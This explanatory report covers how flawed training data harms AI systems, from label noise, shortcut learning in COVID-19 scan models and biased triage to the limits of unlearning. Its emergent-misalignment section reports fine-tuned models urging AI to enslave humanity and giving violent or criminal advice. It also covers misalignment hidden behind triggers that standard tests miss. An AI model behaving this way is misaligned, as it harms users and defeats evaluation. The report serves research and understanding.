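# Training Data Flaws in AI Systems When There Is No Time to Correct Them

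## Training data, trained models and the time left to correct them

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in use today comes from machine learning. Developers collect examples and run a procedure that adjusts numbers in a program until its answers fit the examples, rather than writing a rule for every case. The examples are the training data, the numbers are the program's weights, and the program with its weights set is a model. Hospitals use models to flag patients who are getting worse, carmakers use them to recognise people on the road, and weather services use them to forecast the path of a storm. Chatbots run on models of text.

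If doctors mislabelled some of the scans used to train a model, the model will tend to reproduce their mistakes. If the training data include no patients of a certain kind, the model's output for such a patient is based on data about other people. The usual remedy is to find and correct the bad data, then train the model again. This takes hours for a small model and months for the largest, but people now use AI output for some decisions that they must make within minutes or seconds. If they discover a flaw only then, they cannot correct it in time for that decision.

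### How examples become weights

In supervised training, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, which is the answer the model should give. *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022) explains the method to military readers using the example of a stop sign. A person has probably labelled each photograph. The model classifies the photograph, and the training procedure compares the result with the label and changes the model's weights to reduce the error.

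The same thing in symbols: write x₁ … xₙ for the inputs, y₁ … yₙ for their labels, w for the weights and f(x; w) for the model's output on input x. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output lies from its label. Training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

At each step of the search, the procedure takes the next batch of examples, calculates whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the loss on that batch, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

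Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, needs no human labeller. The input is a stretch of text, mostly from the web, and the label is whatever comes next in it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a fairly small language model with three billion weights, which was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 254,313 steps over 40 hours on 160 processors. Each step covered nearly two million tokens and took about half a second.

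The loss formula uses the labels, whether or not they are correct, so a model that reproduces a wrong label gets a lower loss on that example than one that gives the right answer.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends. The model then computes its output from only those weights and the new input, so deleting the training data would not change how it runs.

### Why deleting one bad example does not repair a finished model

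Deleting the faulty example from the archive therefore does not change the trained model. Someone would have to remove the example's effect from the weights, and how hard that is depends on what was saved during training.

A plain average is easy to correct. If ten readings average 6 and one of them, a 15, turns out to be a typing error, the other nine must average (60 − 15)/9 = 5. The average and the count hold everything the repair needs, but most learning procedures keep less than that. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show the difficulty with a very simple learner that sets an alarm threshold at the lowest reading labelled "positive". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one hospital has positive readings of 5, 6 and 9, another has 5, 8 and 9, and the 5 is later found to be a mistake at both. Training gave both hospitals a threshold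 of 5. Retraining would move the first hospital's threshold to 6 and the second's to 8, but an engineer who has only the finished model and the bad reading cannot tell which answer is right, because the model and the bad reading are the same at both hospitals.

Radić and colleagues generalize this result. They show that when different datasets produce the same model but would produce very different models after the same examples are deleted, no procedure given only the model and the deleted examples can closely match retraining in every case. They find such datasets for medians, thresholds and a standard linear classifier. A learner could avoid the problem by storing its whole dataset inside the model, but the storage required can be large. For thresholds, a learner that must handle up to m deletions has to retain at least on the order of m times as much information about its data as ordinary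 training does. These are worst-case theorems about simple learners. They do not prove that every attempt to remove an example from a large neural network fails, and the same paper notes that common shortcut methods work in some settings and fail in others.

Removing the effect of a bad example is difficult in large networks, though, because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. An example used at step 1,000 of the run above shifted the starting point of the 253,313 steps that followed. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes the outcome as a fusion, in which details of single examples and general features end up in one set of weights, with no separate place for the bad example. Researchers still measure every shortcut against retraining from the beginning without that example.

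### Training data and operational data

Kostopoulos (2019) points out in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that an algorithm requires data for training and then, once trained, requires data again to make decisions. The second kind is operational data, such as a sensor feed, a patient's record or a target database. A wrong output can come from either the training data or the operational data.

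Attackers have the same choice. According to Whitty, they can tamper with the data before a system learns from it or give misleading input to the finished model. Stickers on a stop sign are an example of the second method, and have caused a vision system to misread a sign that any human driver would recognise. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports a similar case, in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph sign and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. Neither attack changed the training data, although better training examples might have made the systems harder to fool.

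Errors from bad input and errors from flawed weights look alike to the person reading the output, but they need different repairs. When the input is bad, a technician can clean the lens or a nurse can correct the record, and the next output will be sound. An error caused by the weights will come back however good the input is.

An AI system can fail even when its training data and the data it meets in use are both accurate, because the two differ. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Popular Science describes a hypothetical robot whose makers trained its camera in the desert glare of the White Sands Missile Range, and which then misinterprets a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning.

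### Four kinds of fault

Faults in the training data themselves come in four kinds, and the formula for the average loss shows how they differ.

Poor data contain wrong labels or inputs too noisy to use. Training adjusts the model to predict the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.

Skewed data contains the wrong proportions of examples, even if each example is sound. Suppose 95 of every 100 examples come from one group of patients and 5 from another. Cutting the small group's average loss by one unit lowers L by 0.05, while the same cut for the large group lowers it by 0.95, nineteen times as much. When the weights cannot fit both groups equally well, training fits the large one better. The result is bias, which is systematic error that affects some groups or kinds of case more than others.

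Missing data leave a coverage gap when a situation that occurs in use has few or no training examples. Training then puts little or no direct constraint on the model's output in that situation, and the output is a by-product of training on other situations. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 raised this problem for driving, and *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) raises it for nuclear warning.

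With poisoned data, an attacker has chosen some of the terms. The arithmetic treats them like any others.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) classifies data problems differently. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's work on weapons, lists the most common data issues as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and discrepancies between development and deployment data. Low-quality data match the poor kind and incomplete data the missing kind. "Incorrect or false" covers both honest mistakes and deliberately planted errors, which are worth separating because an attacker can choose errors that ordinary checks will miss. Skewed samples have no category of their own but fit best under discrepancies, since a sample in the wrong proportions is one way for development data to differ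 from deployment data. UNIDIR had also covered algorithmic bias in a separate report in 2018.

The lists also start from different data. The UNIDIR report *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) starts with the data an autonomous system collects in the field, which must be complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test the system. The fourfold division starts with the training set. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a work on military testing, is closer to the fourfold division because it separates biased, incomplete and unrepresentative training data from poisoned or false data.

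Holland Michel also makes the stronger claim behind the title, that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A simple calculation shows how failures can be both. If a system fails at random once in 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 uses is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, but nobody can predict which use will fail. Failures in real systems are even harder to anticipate, because the failure rate would have to come from tests, which cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

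"Impossible" is too strong a word for all failures. If tests show that a targeting camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers can watch for that mistake. The claim holds for failures that the tests did not reveal. In an example from Popular Science, an infrared sensor registers a cluster of hot radiators as people, and the soldiers would have no reason for suspicion until the shooting was over. In a statement that UNIDIR (2021) issued with the report, Holland Michel acknowledged that all complex weapons fail but called autonomous ones unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* draws the same contrast with mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways.

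Spazian and colleagues observe that the law may be unable to hold anyone responsible for a harm that nobody could specifically foresee, but knowing that all such systems fail may itself be a reason to expect harm.

### Decision window and correction time

The decision window is the time between a system's output and when a person or the system must act on it. Correction time is the total time needed to notice a data fault, trace it, change the system and test the change. Retraining, which people usually have in mind, is included only in the time needed to change the system.

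Some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins where they did not belong. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was a reward signal, a score that marks good answers during training, which happened to favour metaphors about creatures in a personality setting called "Nerdy". That setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other settings. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to leave such creatures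 out unless they were clearly relevant.

Such an instruction can be added without training, as can a filter that blocks certain outputs, but both depend on someone being able to describe the bad output in advance. Developers can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, but only if an earlier version without the fault exists.

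When a repair does require training, the training can take anywhere from hours to months. *TraXion* (2026) trained small models on two databases of hospital records, eICU-CRD and MIMIC-IV, using a single graphics processor. For each database, pretraining took under three hours, and fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, took between one and three. The language model in *EngGPT2* (2026) needed about 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 processors, a week for an intermediate stage and around ten days for fine-tuning and related work. The research group Epoch AI has collected training times up to July 2025. Among the largest models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89 days, xAI's Grok 3 took 90 and GPT-4 took 95. A smaller model, LG's EXAONE 4.0, took 133 days. Weather models in the same collection took from about 16 hours, for FourCastNet by NVIDIA and several universities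 and laboratories, to 64 days, for Huawei's Pangu-Weather.

| Decision or repair | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: emergency braking | About 2 seconds | Arithmetic: a car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds |
| Decision: response to a missile warning | Potentially under 20 minutes | Higgins, for the United States |
| Decision: treating a hospital patient who is deteriorating | Minutes to hours | Rough range; it depends on the illness |
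| Repair: output filter or standing instruction | No training; time to find the fault, write the rule and test it | The Codex instruction, in The Decoder |
| Repair: return to an earlier version | Days from release to withdrawal | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| Repair: fine-tuning | 1 to 3 hours for small hospital-record models; about 10 days for a language model, with related late stages | *TraXion*; *EngGPT2* |
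| Repair: full retraining | 4 to 5 hours for small hospital-record models; about 40 days for EngGPT2; roughly 3 months or more for the largest models | *TraXion*; *EngGPT2*; Epoch AI |

The shortest training run in the table takes about an hour, more than three times the window for a missile warning, and that hour does not include noticing the flaw, tracing it to the data or testing the new model. A hospital could in principle fully retrain a small model while some patients are still waiting for a decision, so computing time is not the obstacle there. But within one shift, someone would also have to suspect the model, find the bad records, and then convince the hospital that the new version is safe.

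The gap has been widening for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also calculates that developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods than to train a model for more than about nine months, and it expects training times to reach that limit around 2027.

However, a decision window opens only when the output appears, and correction can begin as soon as anyone notices the fault, which may be months earlier if someone looks for it. A 40-day repair is quick enough if testers find the flaw in spring and nobody will rely on the system before autumn.

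### Why people cannot go back to the data

People may have to act on a system's output before they can check it. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as almost free of civilians. Soldiers acting on the rating would not necessarily know it was faulty, and in a fast-moving situation they "might not have time to audit" it. They could not inspect the training set in that time, and doing so would help little because it would not show which examples produced the rating.

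In other cases there is time to correct a flaw but no access to the training data. An organisation that buys or downloads a model often receives only the weights, while the examples stay with the developer. It is then much like the engineer with the alarm threshold, who had a model and a known mistake but could not work out the right correction. Even the developer may be unable to read all the data. Reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, one person would need more than 3,000 years to get through the 500 billion tokens used to train the three-billion-weight model described above, and that model is small. Software can search the data far faster, but someone must already suspect a flaw to know what to search for.

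A system may also be out of reach. Whitty expects storage and bandwidth to limit machine learning near the front line, and suggests training on a supercomputer and sending only the finished algorithm forward. This solves the computing problem but leaves the training data behind. In the same article, Whitty calls for a plan to keep deployed models up to date with new data, but concedes that this may be hard in the compressed time of battlefield operations. A longer decision window would not help much here, because a unit with no usable link home would still have the model it set out with, even if it had a week to spare.

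## Wrong labels, misleading shortcuts and narrow flaws with wide effects

Training data can be flawed even when nobody has attacked it. Labellers make mistakes, researchers in a hurry pool whatever images they can find, and developers fine-tune models on bad answers. The harm depends only partly on how many examples are faulty. Errors without a pattern tend to cancel out over many examples, but a model can learn a pattern of errors and may then reproduce it well outside the cases where it arose.

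### Random and one-sided label errors

Suppose a model reads scans and decides whether each one shows a tumour. Write p for the true probability of a tumour, given what the scan looks like. Training supplies only labels, and from enough of them the model learns q, the probability that a scan of that kind carries the label "tumour". If labellers get a share α of the labels wrong at random, and are as likely to err on a tumour as on a healthy scan, then

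q = (1 − α)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − 2α)p

With one label in five wrong, a scan with p = 0.9 gets q = 0.74, and a scan with p = 0.1 gets q = 0.26. Both outputs move towards 0.5, but a scan with p = 0.5 still gets 0.5, so yes/no decisions with a cut-off of 0.5 stay the same. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that a suitable model's decisions still approach the best possible ones as the amount of data grows, unless more than half the labels are wrong.

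Tolerance for wrong labels is even greater when there are more than two possible answers. For a collection such as ImageNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts the limit at 99.9 per cent wrong labels, because the right label remains the most common one as long as the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other 999 classes. Human labellers are unlikely to spread their mistakes so evenly. If they confuse huskies only with wolves, "wolf" becomes the most common label for a husky once they mislabel more than half the huskies.

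Random errors cause other problems. When 40 per cent of labels are wrong, the difference in q between two kinds of scan is a fifth of the difference in p, and a model needs roughly 25 times as many examples to detect it. Some learning procedures, such as AdaBoost, which gives extra weight to examples it has so far got wrong, are highly susceptible even to evenly spread errors. The reassuring result also depends on the cut-off of 0.5. A hospital might want an alert at a risk of 10 per cent, because missing a case is worse than a false alarm. With one label in ten wrong, q can never fall below 0.1, so the alert would sound for every patient.

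One-sided labelling errors can change decisions even at a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose labellers miss 30 per cent of tumours but never mark a healthy scan as a tumour. Then q = 0.7p, and q reaches 0.5 only when p reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A patient with a 70 per cent chance of a tumour gets an output of 0.49 and is not flagged. More data labelled the same way would not help, because it would only make the model's estimate of q more exact.

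| Labelling errors | What the model learns | True probability at which a cut-off of 0.5 flags a scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | q = p | 0.50 |
| 20% of tumours and 20% of healthy scans | q = 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.50 |
| 30% of tumours, no healthy scans | q = 0.7p | 0.71 |
| 30% of healthy scans, no tumours | q = 0.3 + 0.7p | 0.29 |

Clearer scans would not correct these shifts because the fault is in the model's weights, unlike in the strike in Minab, Iran, where the fault was in outdated operational data.

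Statisticians call learning from labels that miss some positives positive-unlabelled learning. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains that a model trained naively on such labels estimates the chance that an example is labelled positive, when the user wants the chance that it is positive. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) corrects this by dividing the output by the label frequency, the share of true positives that labellers caught. In the example, 0.49/0.7 restores the patient's 0.7. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35 gives the same classifications. Either change takes seconds and needs no retraining, so this is one of the few data faults that someone could correct before an urgent decision.

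But they would have to know the label frequency, and they cannot work it out from the training labels alone. If 7 per cent of scans carry a positive label, perhaps 10 per cent show tumours and labellers caught 70 per cent of them, or 7 per cent show tumours and labellers caught them all. Experts would have to re-read a sample of scans to find out.

The correction also assumes that the missed tumours are a random selection. Suppose labellers catch 95 per cent of large tumours, 40 per cent of small ones and 70 per cent overall. Two scans with p = 0.9, one suggesting a large tumour and the other a small one, get outputs of about 0.86 and 0.36. Dividing by 0.7 turns these into 1.22, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.51, which is far too low.

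### Shortcuts and the COVID-19 scans

A model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct. A team might collect 1,000 X-rays of infected patients from a hospital that prints the letter R in the corner of its images, and 1,000 X-rays of healthy people from a hospital that does not. The rule "R means infected" would fit the training data perfectly, so no rule about lungs could achieve a lower loss. The rule would also score 100 per cent on any images the team set aside as a test, because they come from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital that prints R on all its images, a model that had learned this rule would flag every patient as infected.

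Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built models in conditions that made shortcuts likely. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that laboratories could not keep up with the demand for tests and that some tests took days, while X-rays were fast, cheap and available almost everywhere. By 7 April 2020, the review *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* had found 47 models for diagnosing the disease, 34 of them based on medical images.

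Many teams took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes this as close to the worst case, because any systematic difference between the sources matches the diagnosis perfectly. Age could be one such difference. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* mentions a model that was useful only for telling children from adults, since children were far less likely to have COVID-19.

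In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts and colleagues reviewed models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers and preprints that appeared between January and early October 2020, of which 415 passed a first screening. After a quality check, they kept 61 in their preprint and 62 in the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

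That verdict applies to the models of 2020. Later studies show that the problem also affected newer models, though to varying degrees. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia on Chest Imaging*, a comparison from January 2026, includes a 2021 model that detected 97 to 98 per cent of COVID-19 cases in images from its own hospital but only 80 to 82 per cent in a multinational collection. It also includes a 2025 study in which a model distinguished COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia with 76.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.8 per cent for four radiologists. That result is useful, but more modest than the very high accuracies that teams announced in 2020.

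Few developers have tested their models on images from a place that contributed no training data, which would expose a shortcut. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review from October 2025, screened 318 records and excluded 211 because they reported no such test. Only six studies met all its criteria. Models that predict the course of COVID-19 have a similar record. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a study from December 2024, started with 784 models and found 144 that suited its question, but could test only four on patients in low- and middle-income countries. The study dropped 35 models for a high risk of bias and 11 because nobody had published or would supply enough detail to run them. It dropped the other 94 because the patient records lacked the necessary measurements, which is not evidence against the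 models.

A drop in performance on outside images does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* describes a model that an international consortium built from 1,286 CT scans from several centres. On 400 outside scans, the model traced the outline of the lungs as well as before, with an overlap score of 0.97 out of 1, but its score for tracing diseased areas fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Different scanners or patients could explain the drop.

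Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested for shortcuts more directly by hiding the part of each chest X-ray that a doctor would look at. Every model they had trained on the PadChest collection still did better than chance, so those models must have been using something else in the picture. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the patient's position or text on the image can serve as a shortcut, and adding more data does not necessarily help. In the two-hospital example, another 10,000 images from the same places would confirm the rule about the letter R.

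A doctor who sees one output for one patient could not detect any of this, because a model that relies on the letter R in a scan can give the same answer as one that relies on the lungs.

### Emergent misalignment

A shortcut misleads a model within one task, but bad examples of one task can also change how a language model behaves on others. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025, and again in *Nature* in January 2026, and named it emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means that the model gives answers its developers would reject as harmful or malicious.

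The training set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code had a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. According to Nature Asia (2026), the publisher's regional site, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and it gave some users violent advice.

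The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected after seeing interesting answers to them, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The lower figure better reflects how often the model misbehaved, though it is still striking for a model trained only on code.

Betley's team also trained models on two control sets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because its answers were the same as those in the harmful set. Insecure code was evidently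 not enough by itself, and the team suggested that the effect depended on whether the answer implied bad intentions.

#### Bad advice, mixed data and the limits of the effect

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect outside programming in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every set caused misalignment. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones, and they are harder to spot when checking data by eye. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model can also pass on its misalignment to a model trained on number sequences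 it generates.

Every answer in these artificial datasets was wrong. Real data would normally contain a mixture, so Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, or when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong. With ordinary text by human writers, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. These results give little reason to expect a handful of careless mistakes to turn a model malicious. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also looked for a safe share of incorrect data. Their abstract reports dramatic damage to performance when 10 to 25 per cent of the data is incorrect, but their results section calls the effect of the same share insignificant. This inconsistency makes their proposed threshold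 of 50 per cent correct data weak evidence.

The effect also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models with openly available weights. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, and both were very large (235 billion and 671 billion weights). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Turner and colleagues that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only on the versions specialised for programming.

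Bad advice can misalign smaller models too, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned on their main test. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with seven billion weights gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, up from less than 5 per cent. Format seems to explain part of the difference between code and advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) put the same content into both forms and found that the code form produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average.

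A single rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice tended to give users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested this systematically with eight models, 13 training sets and 3,202 test items covering behaviours such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which of these behaviours had increased. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase, so the bad answers were responsible, not fine-tuning itself.

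#### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by the characters that a model learns from its pretraining text. Web text contains villains, cynics and people giving sarcastic advice, and a model that predicts such text well must represent how they talk. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens these representations because a villain is more likely to give such answers, so strengthening them lowers the loss. This also makes the villain's other behavior more likely. To test the idea, the researchers separated the model's internal activity into features and found one that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

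Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent by strengthening a single feature. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a flaw in a small fine-tuning set does its damage by drawing on material already in the pretraining data.

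Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question lay to the training examples in the model's internal activity. Questions closer to the training examples tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect match). Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. They also found that no single internal "direction" accounted for misalignment in every model. When they took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its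 scores on particular questions afterwards.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The experiments with features show that strengthening a villainous character can cause misalignment, but they do not predict which questions will bring it out, whereas distance from the training data does. Both findings would make sense if fine-tuning strengthened the character mainly for inputs that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar when they write of "conditional personas". In November 2026 Domingues and colleagues still considered the question open, because researchers had tested each explanation on different models and data.

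#### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by training for less time. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. In the experiments with medical advice, stopping early never worked on the main test because misalignment appeared early in training.

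Misalignment may be harder to repair after training than early results suggested. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by training on insecure code and reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw a rapid recovery when they retrained a smaller model on good financial advice, and the model seemed to resist later attempts to misalign it. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

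Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem with such repairs, which can leave misalignment that the standard questions miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when the same questions came with an instruction to answer in a template that looked like code, 22.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned with only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture. The shares of bad data that Wang and colleagues found tolerable may therefore reflect the questions they asked. Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such conversations, 0.41 per cent of answers with the template were misaligned, compared with none for a model never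 trained on the insecure code.

The cue can be an everyday topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were harmful, and all the harmful ones were for fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. One of the original control sets had a similar effect in a newer model. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions came with a note about preparing a class.

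These cues were features that the bad examples shared by accident, and testers can look for them only if they know what the bad examples were like. An organisation that received the weights without the training data does not know this, and it may first discover the fault in an answer that someone has to act on.

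## How skewed data produces unequal errors

A model can have a low overall error rate and still be wrong often for one group of people. Suppose a hospital's patients fall into two groups, one with 95 per cent of the patients and the other with 5 per cent, and the model is wrong for 2 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 per cent. Among 10,000 patients, the model makes 190 errors in the large group and 100 in the small one, so about a third of the errors affect 5 per cent of the patients.

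Training that minimises average error does not necessarily correct this. For every 10,000 patients, a second model that was wrong 3 per cent of the time for everyone would make 85 fewer errors in the small group but 95 more in the large group, so its overall error rate would be slightly worse. Training would therefore favour the first model, as would a developer who looked only at the overall rate.

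### Sampling, measurement and stand-in outcomes

The example assumes that the training data match the hospital's patients. If the small group supplied only 1 per cent of the training examples, the first model's error rate across all the training examples would be 2.18 per cent and the second model's would still be 3.0 per cent, so the first would look even better. This mismatch is called sampling bias, and collecting more examples from the underrepresented group can reduce it.

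Bias can also come from what people record. Pain has no objective marker, so hospital records contain what clinicians believed about a patient's pain and what they prescribed for it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men received an opioid. A model trained to predict prescriptions from such records would learn to recommend opioids less often for women, and a test on similar records would count those recommendations as correct. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, has the same problem. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies have found differences by sex, race, language and insurance status in the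 urgency levels emergency departments assign. These label errors run in one direction and their rate varies between groups, so a single correction factor cannot remove them.

A third kind of bias arises when developers cannot measure the outcome they care about and train the model on a substitute. The best-known case is a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it used healthcare spending as a substitute for illness. Aljohani and colleagues explain that past spending on Black patients had been lower, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than it gave white patients who were no sicker.

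A model can treat two groups unequally even if it predicts every patient's spending exactly. As an invented example, suppose illness is measured in points, and a hospital spends $1,000 a year per point on one group but $700 on another, whose members find it harder to get appointments. If a programme admits everyone with predicted spending of at least $7,000, members of the first group get in at 7 points and members of the second at 10. More billing records would not correct this, because they would contain the same difference in spending.

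Obermeyer's team found that the bias shrank when the algorithm was trained to predict health as well as cost. Aljohani and colleagues cite the case as a reason to examine variables such as insurance and earlier emergency visits, which may predict patients' outcomes but also reflect who could get care. In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) notes that hospitals had carried out risk assessments and obtained ethics approvals for systems that later failed, and hypothesizes that the people running them may not have understood what the systems predicted.

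### The emergency-department study

The source of a bias is harder to find in language models, because their pretraining text contains a great deal of writing about patients and nobody chose a triage outcome as the training target. Researchers therefore test for bias by changing the description of a patient while keeping the medical facts the same.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai did this on a large scale in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six for each combination of model, case and background. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal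 in the Eyes of AI*.

The models sometimes changed their advice on triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation when only the patient's background had changed. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those described as low-income. Some models also recommended more care for certain groups without a medical reason. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports that models recommended mental health assessments for patients described as belonging to some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than their cases warranted.

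Errors in both directions can harm patients. A patient who should have had a scan may leave with an undetected bleed, while a patient sent for an unnecessary psychiatric assessment may wait longer for treatment of their actual complaint. The experiment shows that the description influenced the advice, but not which training examples were responsible.

#### Tests on newer models

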